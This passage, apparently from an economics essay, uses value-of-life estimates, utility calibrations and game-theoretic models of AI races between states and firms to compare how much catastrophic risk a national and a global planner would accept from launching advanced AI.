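| Robinson and colleagues, elasticity 1.5 | $9.4 million | $21,000 | 440 |
| Robinson and colleagues, elasticity 1 | $9.4 million | $160,000 | 59 |
| Viscusi and Masterman, group averages | $6.4 million | $107,000 | 60 |

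Robinson and colleagues suggest a further check for deaths among the very young. It divides the value of a statistical life by the years an average adult has left, then multiplies the result by the child's remaining years. If the adult has 40 years left, a value of $21,000 comes to about $530 a year. A newborn expected to live 64 years, the average in Africa, would then be valued at $34,000, and about 275 such deaths would equal one American adult's.

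That $530 is only about half of the person's yearly income. Jones cites the economist Sherwin Rosen's argument that a year of life should be worth at least what a person consumes in it, since anyone would give up that consumption to be alive to have it. Robinson and colleagues set a floor of 20 times yearly income, but it assumes only 20 more years of life. The $530 figure can be reconciled with Rosen's argument if people discount their later years heavily.

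The evidence behind the elasticity is thin. Robinson and colleagues found 26 usable studies from 15 countries, all of which are now middle- or high-income. They excluded 12 of the 27 estimates because the value of a life was implausibly high or low relative to income, and the remaining 15 implied an average elasticity of 1.5. One reason for exclusion was a ratio of value to income above the American ratio. Any estimate from a poorer country that passes this test must imply an elasticity above 1, so the screening partly produced the result.

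Masterman and Viscusi find lower elasticities in *The Income Elasticity of Global Values of a Statistical Life*, about 1.0 in poorer countries and 0.55 in richer ones. Hammitt and Robinson (2011), in *The Income Elasticity of the Value per Statistical Life*, warn against applying the low elasticities found within the United States to much poorer populations. At an elasticity of 0.5, a person living on $1,000 a year would pay $124, an eighth of their income, to avoid a 1-in-10,000 risk of death. Estimates also depend on the exchange rate used to compare incomes. Malawi's income per person in 2015 was $1,120 adjusted for local prices but $340 at the market exchange rates that Viscusi and Masterman use.

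Even a perfect estimate would not be what the planner needs. Robinson and colleagues stress that the value of a statistical life is not the value a society places on preventing a certain death. It is a sensible guide for a health ministry spending its own citizens' taxes, because a family with $1,000 a year may need food more than a slightly safer road. But with an AI launch, others would be imposing the risk on Malawians, who would pay little to avoid it because they have little money, not because they care less about staying alive. Lloyd's Register Foundation's *Equity, Transferability and Global Application* (2026) separates the question of when adjusting for income creates inequity from the question of how to adjust.

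### Exporting Jones's American calibration

A utility function can correct for this by giving an extra dollar more value when it goes to a poorer person. If γ, the curvature over consumption, is 1.5, an extra dollar is worth 440 times as much to someone on $1,000 a year as to someone on $57,900. This offsets the 440-to-1 ratio in the table, so the two deaths count the same.

Jones's function behaves very differently at low incomes. With average American consumption of about $40,000 set to 1, γ at 2 and the constant ū at 7, the value of a year, as a multiple of the person's own consumption, is:

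v(c) = 7c − 1

This formula gives the American value of 6 at $40,000 and 2.5 at $20,000. The value reaches zero at one-seventh of American consumption, about $5,700. Below that it is negative, so in the model a year of a poor person's life is worse than being dead. With γ at 3, the formula becomes 6.5c² − 0.5, which turns negative below about $11,100. The next table, calculated from Jones's formula, also shows where a year's value falls below the minimum that Rosen's argument requires.

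| γ | A year is worth nothing at | A year is worth just its own consumption at |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | $270 |
| 1.5 | $2,500 | $5,600 |
| 2 | $5,700 | $11,400 |
| 3 | $11,100 | $19,200 |

A large share of humanity falls below these thresholds. In 2015, India's income per person was about a tenth of America's, well below one-seventh. Yet people on such incomes buy medicine, avoid danger and take their children to clinics, which would make little sense if their lives were worse than death.

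The error comes from applying Jones's function far beyond the data that Jones fitted it to. American evidence fixes the value of a year at one level of consumption, and γ determines the value at every other level. In Jones's function, the income elasticity of the value of life is γ + 1/v, or about 2.2 at the American average when γ is 2, and it rises as people get poorer. Cross-country estimates run from about 1 to 1.5, so the function makes the value of life drop much faster as income falls than the evidence suggests.

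This matters a great deal to a planner who wants a cutoff for everyone, but it matters little for Jones's results, which concern people who start at the American average and become richer.

### Someone living on $4,000 a year

Jones expects poorer people to accept more risk from AI. "Getting an extra thousand dollars is really valuable when you're poor", Jones says in an article from the Stanford Graduate School of Business. In Jones's first model, with γ at 2 and a 1 percent yearly risk of extinction, someone starting on $4,000 would run the AI for about 27 years and accept a total risk of 24 percent. The average American would accept only 4 percent, because they start much closer to the same target level of consumption.

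The second model, which includes health, gives an even larger difference. Jones does not work out a case for low incomes, but the published formula can be applied to them. At $4,000, consumption is a tenth of the American average, so each year's shortfall from the welfare ceiling of 7 starts at 10 instead of 1. The other inputs are Jones's.

| Future | Welfare at the ceiling | Shortfall | Total | Cutoff |
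|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 7 / 0.02 = 350 | 10 / 0.04 = 250 | 100 | |
| 10% growth only | 7 / 0.02 = 350 | 10 / 0.12 = 83.3 | 266.7 | 62.5% |
| Halved mortality only | 7 / 0.015 = 466.7 | 10 / 0.035 = 285.7 | 181.0 | 44.7% |
| Both | 7 / 0.015 = 466.7 | 10 / 0.115 = 87.0 | 379.7 | 73.7% |

The cutoff is about 74 percent, compared with 29 percent for the average American. The calculation gives both people the same mortality rates, so the gap does not show that people in poor countries, who die younger, have more to gain from AI's medical benefits. For the poorer person, income growth alone justifies a risk of 62 percent, and halving mortality adds only 11 points. For the American, growth alone justifies 5 percent, and halving mortality adds 24 points.

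Halved mortality alone gives a cutoff of 45 percent, well above the American 26 percent, but this too is largely an effect of income. At $4,000 a year, the present year has a value of −3 in the model. With ordinary growth of 2 percent, a year of life takes about 18 years to reach a positive value. Longer lives are valuable in this calculation because they let more people reach the richer years that follow. With 10 percent growth, the value becomes positive in less than four years, which is why growth raises the cutoff so much.

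Below about $2,900 a year, the future without AI has a negative value, so in the model it is worse than extinction. At $2,000 the cutoff is about 151 percent, which is meaningless as a probability and implies that the planner would prefer certain extinction to carrying on without AI. With γ at 3, this already happens at $6,400, so the $4,000 case has no usable answer. The 74 percent figure comes from a narrow range of incomes where the calibration is wrong but the cutoff is still between zero and 100 percent.

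### Repairing the calculation

One fix is to choose a separate constant for poor countries, based on evidence about what people there pay for safety. If the elasticity is 1.5, a tenfold fall in consumption lowers the value of a year of life from 6 times annual consumption to about 1.9 times, or $7,600 for someone who consumes $4,000 a year. With the constant set to match and γ still at 2, the cutoff for growth and halved mortality together falls from 74 percent to 35 percent.

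This works within one country but causes problems when a planner compares countries. Matching the value of 1.9 requires a constant of 29 instead of 7. At 10 percent growth, someone who starts on $4,000 reaches American consumption in 23 years. The planner would then assign that person 28 units of welfare a year, but only 6 to an American with the same consumption. A global planner needs one function that gives sensible values at every income.

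Economists who compare living standards across countries have the same need. *The Quantity and Quality of Life and the Evolution of World Inequality* (Becker, Philipson and Soares, 2005) found that inequality between countries had fallen when longevity was counted along with income, although inequality in income alone had not fallen up to the 1990s. A function that gave life in poor countries a negative value would have counted many of their gains in longevity as losses.

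Jones and Klenow (2010), in *Beyond GDP?*, imagine a person who will live a whole life in a randomly assigned position in some country, and ask what fraction of American consumption would make life in the United States equally attractive. Their main version sets γ at 1, so the value of a year falls slowly as income falls, and life has a positive value in every country they study. When they set γ at 1.5 or 2, life no longer has a positive value in every country. They therefore add a fixed amount to everyone's consumption inside the utility function, 5 percent of the American average in one case and 20 percent in the other, so that the person does not prefer death to life in a country like Malawi. They chose round numbers large enough to do this, so the adjustment makes the results usable but is not evidence of what a year in Malawi is worth.

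Even when a year of life in a poor country has a positive value, that value can be very small. In Jones and Klenow's main results, a life expectancy of 61 lowers South Africa's welfare by more than a life expectancy of 50 lowers Malawi's, because each lost year counts for less in the poorer country. The gap in living standards between the United States and Malawi is 106 to 1 if they value the lost years at a Malawian's welfare, and 796 to 1 if they value them at an American's. They use the smaller figure as their benchmark because it is more conservative, but concede that giving low life expectancy so little weight in very poor countries "seems extreme".

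Their added constant of 20 percent also fixes Jones's AI model. With γ at 2, a year at $4,000 is then worth 1.5 times its consumption, and no level of consumption above zero gives a negative value. The next table compares the fixes, using Jones's growth, mortality and discount rates throughout. The figures are calculated from the formulas, except for Jones's published results for the average American with growth.

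| Calculation | 10% growth only | Halved mortality only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average American, Jones's function | 5% | 26% | 29% |
| $4,000 a year, Jones's function | 62% | 45% | 74% |
| $4,000 a year, separate constant | 12% | 27% | 35% |
| $4,000 a year, Jones and Klenow's added constant | 34% | 31% | 52% |
| Any income, equal years | 0% | 25% | 25% |

Jones is probably right that poorer people have reason to accept more risk for faster growth, though the repaired figures of 12 and 34 percent leave the size of the effect very uncertain. But halving mortality justifies a risk of between 25 and 31 percent at $4,000 a year, close to the American figure, if a year of life in poverty has a reasonable positive value. A planner who argues that AI's medical benefits justify more risk in poor countries therefore has to show that AI would lengthen lives there by a larger proportion, not just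 that incomes are lower.

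## How a global planner's cutoff compares with one country's

If a year of life counts the same everywhere, a global planner can combine rich and poor countries by adding up everyone's years. The resulting cutoff may be higher or lower than that of the country developing the AI, depending on where people gain most.

### An average of national cutoffs

For each country, let N be the population, V₀ the years an average person has left without AI, and V₁ the years that person would have if AI succeeded. The national cutoff is 1 − V₀/V₁, as before. A global planner compares the total years in the two futures:

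global cutoff = 1 − Σ(N × V₀) / Σ(N × V₁)

Here Σ means the sum over all countries. Because V₀ equals V₁ × (1 − national cutoff), this is the same as:

global cutoff = Σ(N × V₁ × national cutoff) / Σ(N × V₁)

The global cutoff is therefore an average of the national cutoffs, with each country weighted by its population times V₁, so it lies between the lowest and highest national cutoffs. If every country has the same cutoff, the global cutoff is also the same, however many people there are, as in Jones's first model.

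The weights include V₁ because extinction would destroy the years of life that successful AI would have brought. A country whose people would live very long lives after AI would lose more of those years, so its weight is larger than its share of the population.

The global planner's cutoff differs from the national planner's only if AI extends people's remaining years by a different proportion abroad than at home. The same gain justifies more risk for people with fewer years left. Ten extra years justify a 25 percent risk for someone with 30 years left, but only 17 percent for someone with 50. People in rich and poor regions have roughly the same number of years left on average, so the global cutoff is higher than a rich country's only if AI adds more years in poor countries.

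### Four illustrations

The cases below are illustrative. They assume that the country developing AI has 1 billion people, that 7 billion people live elsewhere, and that everyone has 40 years left to live. The last column uses the timing rule described earlier, under which each planner waits to launch until the risk has fallen to a fixed fraction of its own cutoff. It also assumes that the risk starts above both planners' launch thresholds and falls by 10 percent a year.

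| Case | Years with AI at home | Years with AI elsewhere | National cutoff | Global cutoff | Who would launch first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone's remaining years double | 80 | 80 | 50% | 50% | Neither |
| Catch-up in mortality | 44 | 50 | 9% | 19% | Global planner, by 7 years |
| Years double at home, and elsewhere 20 years later | 80 | 64 | 50% | 40% | National planner, by 2 years |
| Years double at home, with a smaller gain elsewhere | 80 | 50 | 50% | 26% | National planner, by 6 years |

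Only catch-up makes the global planner less cautious than the national one. In that case, the country's size hardly matters. If the country had 340 million people, about as many as the United States, and the world total stayed at 8 billion, the global cutoff would be about 20 percent instead of 19.

In the case with a 20-year delay, everyone faces the extinction risk immediately, but most people wait 20 years for the benefit. The calculation assumes a constant death rate of one in 40 a year, so about 39 percent of people in other countries die before the treatment arrives. If everyone instead had exactly 40 years left, and the treatment doubled their remaining years when it arrived, people in other countries would live another 60 years and the global cutoff would be 36 percent.

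If everyone gets radical life extension, a global planner's cutoff is almost the same as one country's. A life of 1,400 years gives a cutoff of 97.1 percent where people have 41 years left, as in western Europe in 2000, and 96.9 percent where they have 44 years left, as in South Asia. The case for a higher global cutoff is therefore strongest when AI brings ordinary medical progress to people who now lack it.

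### Who gains and who loses

A risk that is acceptable in total can still make most people worse off. In the last case in the table, at a 26 percent risk, the 1 billion people at home would have an expected 60 years instead of 40, while the other 7 billion would have 37. In total, the gains at home would balance the losses elsewhere.

Unequal access to radical life extension makes this much worse. If people at home lived 1,400 years and everyone else got ten extra years, the global planner's cutoff would be an 82 percent risk of catastrophe. At that risk, people elsewhere could expect only nine more years of life.

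Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, call this problem a risk externality. Their example is a girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would share the risk of extinction. They argue that fairness entitles her to a corresponding share of the benefits if AI succeeds. They also propose, as a general principle, that policymakers should consider compensating people for risks others impose on them, because compensation may be impossible once the harm has happened.

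Under the cutoff formula, someone with 40 years left needs about four and a half extra years to make up for a 10 percent risk of catastrophe, ten for 20 percent, and 40 for 50 percent. A planner who refused to leave any country worse off on average would have to use the lowest national cutoff, which is 20 percent in the last case in the table. Using that cutoff would still not mean that people had consented, since many might reject the bargain.

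Catch-up reverses the conflict between the global planner and the country developing the AI. At a 19 percent risk, people in that country would each expect to lose more than four years, while people elsewhere would gain about seven months. A government that answered only to its own citizens would accept a risk of at most 9 percent. Under the global planner's higher cutoff, the country would have to accept a danger mainly for other people's benefit.

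### Priority for the worse off

As Bostrom argues, prioritarianism, which gives extra weight to the worst-off, favours an earlier launch. This effect is slightly weaker if people also care about others, because extra weight for the old then gives some extra weight to the younger people they love.

The argument is strongest when the planner gives priority to people with few years left. Suppose half the world has 10 years left, the other half has 70, and AI would add 20 years to every life. Counting everyone equally gives a cutoff of 33 percent. Giving double weight to people with 10 years left raises it to 40 percent.

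Giving priority to people whose whole lives will be short also favours haste in rich countries. Bostrom suggests that people now around 80 may have the shortest total lives there, because younger people can expect decades of medical progress and centenarians have already lived longer than most people will. He thinks the result for poor countries is unclear without detailed calculations.

Giving priority to poor countries changes the global cutoff much less. If the planner doubles the weight of everyone outside the country developing AI, the cutoff in the catch-up case rises by less than one percentage point, because those people already make up most of the total. In the case where people elsewhere gain less, the cutoff falls from 26 to 23 percent. Extra weight for a group raises the global cutoff only if that group gains proportionally more than everyone else. When every year counts equally,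 age and sickness therefore matter more to the argument than country does.

### The argument for faster development

Someone might argue from these calculations that AI development should go faster than individual countries would choose, for the sake of people who now die early in poor countries. The argument needs four premises:

- People elsewhere would gain proportionally more than people in the country developing AI.
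- The gains would actually reach them.
- The speed of AI development is what holds those gains back.
- Waiting would buy too little extra safety to be worth the deaths it allows.

Death rates elsewhere could fall to the level of high-income countries, which supports the claim that people there would gain more. But the illustration overstates the gain. It gives the average living person ten extra years, which is about what a newborn outside the high-income countries would gain, and adults would gain less. With a gain of five years elsewhere and none at home, the national cutoff would be zero and the global one about 10 percent. The difference is still clear, but this gain justifies a much smaller risk than the figures for radical life extension do. The justified risk would be smaller still if better-funded clinics or narrower AI tools could provide the same five years.

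In the original catch-up case, at least 40 percent of people elsewhere would also have to receive the full ten years for the global cutoff to exceed the national one. Delaying the treatment for people elsewhere lowers the global cutoff less than excluding them. If they all got it ten years late, about as long as poor countries waited for HIV drugs, the global cutoff would fall from 19 to about 15 percent. The delay would have to reach about 37 years before the global cutoff fell to the national one.

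Bostrom notes that citizens of a country leading AI development might benefit more than others, but leaves this outside the scope of his timing paper. The possibility matters a great deal to this comparison. The same technology could produce either the catch-up case or the case where other countries gain less, depending on prices, patents and whether poor countries have working clinics.

Faster discovery helps poor countries if treatments still reach them the same number of years after discovery. But if a country could not use a treatment until it finished training staff and building clinics in 2045, it would make no difference there whether AI invented the treatment in 2030 or 2035.

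Cutting the diffusion lag is an alternative to launching earlier. Suppose a treatment would reach poor countries 20 years after launch. Cutting the lag to ten years would bring it to them just as soon as launching AI ten years earlier. But with risk falling by 10 percent a year, the earlier launch would raise the chance of extinction from 10 percent to about 29 percent. A global planner who could shorten the lag would have a strong reason to do that first, although an earlier launch would also benefit people in rich countries sooner.

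Leading AI countries might have selfish as well as generous reasons to share AI's benefits. *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists economic growth in poorer countries, greater control for those countries over their own technology, and geopolitical aims such as cooperation on AI governance. The geopolitical aims could appeal to a government that cares mainly about its own citizens, since sharing might persuade other countries to accept common safety rules.

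AI could also make it much easier for rich countries to afford aid. Bostrom and colleagues describe a future in which 5 percent of world output would pay everyone a basic income of $40,000 a year and provide advanced health care. This would require an economy 50 to 75 times larger than in 2017. Whether a rich country gave anything would then matter more than whether it gave 1 percent or 10 percent. This helps the case for speed, because rich countries that have not paid for clinics today might do so once the cost was trivial. But that level of wealth is distant, and many people would die before the economy reached it.

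The premise that waiting adds too little safety is the hardest to support. In the catch-up case, with Bostrom's death rate of 2.5 percent a year, waiting another year is worthwhile for the global planner if it lowers the risk by half a percentage point, and often a smaller reduction will do. For the national planner, a quarter of a point is enough. These reductions are small, even though Bostrom's high death rate overstates the harm of waiting.

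In the scenario in *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a year of safety research with 5 percent of a company's computing power reduces the danger of every later model by about 64 percent. If risk fell that fast, the global planner in the catch-up case would launch only about eight months before the national planner, instead of seven years. But the 64 percent figure is based on the AI Futures Project's judgments, so it is weak evidence against the premise.

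In Gan's work on risk ceilings, a regulator could keep the chance of losing control of AI near 1 percent a month while delaying development by no more than a year only if safety research were at least 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes. If research is less productive than that, keeping the risk that low would require a longer delay.

Slow safety progress widens the gap between the planners' launch thresholds, but it also makes an early launch more dangerous. If risk fell by only 1 percent a year, then in the catch-up case the national planner would launch at a risk of about 6 percent and the global planner at about 13 percent. A starting risk of 30 percent would take decades to fall to either level.

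### The risk a country actually takes

A planner's cutoff may be far from the risk that companies and governments actually take. In the catch-up case, if the choice is between launching now and never launching, the two planners disagree only when the risk is between 9 and 19 percent. Both would launch at a risk of 5 percent, but neither would at 30 percent, where the global planner's higher cutoff would be no reason to speed up.

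If waiting can make AI safer, the planners disagree over a much lower range of risks. With risk falling by 10 percent a year, the national planner would launch once it reached 1.7 percent and the global planner once it reached 3.6 percent. If the risk at launch were 5 percent, the median estimate in the AI Impacts survey, both would want more time. The global planner would want faster development only if companies were on course to launch at a risk below 3.6 percent.

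Competition can make countries launch at much higher risks than that. Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two states racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, AI that can do any mental work people can. The state that deploys first pays the development cost I. With probability π the AI is safe and worth V, of which the other state receives a share S. Otherwise, each state suffers a catastrophe that costs it D. The payoffs are:

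leader = (1 − S) × π × V − (1 − π) × D − I

follower = S × π × V − (1 − π) × D

The loss from catastrophe is the same in both lines, so it cancels out when a state compares leading with following. Making the catastrophe ten times worse would not change that comparison. Tan contrasts this with nuclear deterrence, where a state that holds back can expect to survive, so a more destructive war gives it a stronger reason not to attack.

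The next table shows the risk cutoffs for these payoffs, assuming that safe AI is worth 50, developing it costs 10, and each state loses 100 in a catastrophe. These three values are made up, and the cutoffs come from Tan's formulas.

| Division of the benefits | State racing a rival | State deciding with no rival | Planner for both states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 80% | 27% | 16% |
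| Even split | Would rather follow | 12% | 16% |

When the winner gets all the benefits, a state in a race deploys AI at far higher risk than it would accept if it were acting alone. The joint planner accepts less risk than a state acting alone, because it counts the harm to both states. If the two states split the benefits evenly, neither wants to go first, and the joint planner accepts more risk than a state acting alone. As in the four illustrations, a global planner can be more or less cautious than a single country, depending on who gets the benefits.

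Tan's model is the closest published comparison of rival states with a joint planner, but it measures AI by its economic value. There appears to be no published model that compares national and global optima and also includes health. Adding health might change the results, because a cure may be easier to share than a military advantage. If medical benefits reached both states, the joint planner would have more reason to accept risk, but the reward for winning the race would not increase. If the winner kept the cures, the race would intensify.

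The cancellation also depends on Tan's strong assumption that if one state holds back, the other deploys anyway, with the same chance of catastrophe. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) instead lets each state choose between racing, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe, and pausing to make AI as safe as possible. Restraint can then reduce the danger, so the harm a catastrophe would cause affects the decision.

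If states think losing control would be bad enough, each prefers to pause whatever the other does. If they think it would be less bad, both may prefer a joint pause but hesitate because they do not trust each other. When two states are almost level and fear defeat more than catastrophe, racing is the only stable outcome, even if both expect it to end badly. Roussel and colleagues find that a smaller advantage for the winner makes a joint pause easier to sustain. Sharing the benefits could therefore weaken the incentive to race as well as help people in poor countries.

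Companies face a similar choice. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that risk disaster when their AI gets ahead of safety research. When the danger is low, racing is the only stable outcome of the kind it studies. At intermediate danger, the firms may either race or hold back, and at high danger racing is no longer stable. The firms count only their own lost profits, not other people's deaths, so they can race at risks that a global planner would reject. Restraint is harder when the firms hide new capabilities from each other.

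*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* finds that once the market is large enough, firms race even though they expect reaching AGI to leave them worse off. If the prospect of valuable medicines makes the market bigger, it could raise the risk that firms take by more than it raises the risk that a planner would tolerate.

A country that wants less risk cannot always get it by slowing down alone. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leading country with a rival six months behind. A monthly limit on risk in the leading country reduces the chance that its own AI causes a catastrophe, but raises the chance of one worldwide if the rival keeps racing. The rival can catch up late in the process, when AI is most dangerous.

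Both countries gain if they both pause, but each could benefit from secretly continuing. Computing power keeps growing during the pause, so a country that cheats needs less and less time to catch up. In Gan's example, the agreement can last about 19 months before the monitoring needed to prevent cheating costs more than the pause is worth to one of the countries. Halving the cost of monitoring extends this to about 32 months, while doubling the cost makes the agreement impossible from the start.

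Those pauses are far shorter than either planner would want in the catch-up case. If the risk started at 50 percent and fell by 10 percent a year, the global planner would wait 25 years and the national planner 32 years. An agreement that ended after 32 months would leave the risk at about 38 percent, twice the global cutoff and four times the national one.
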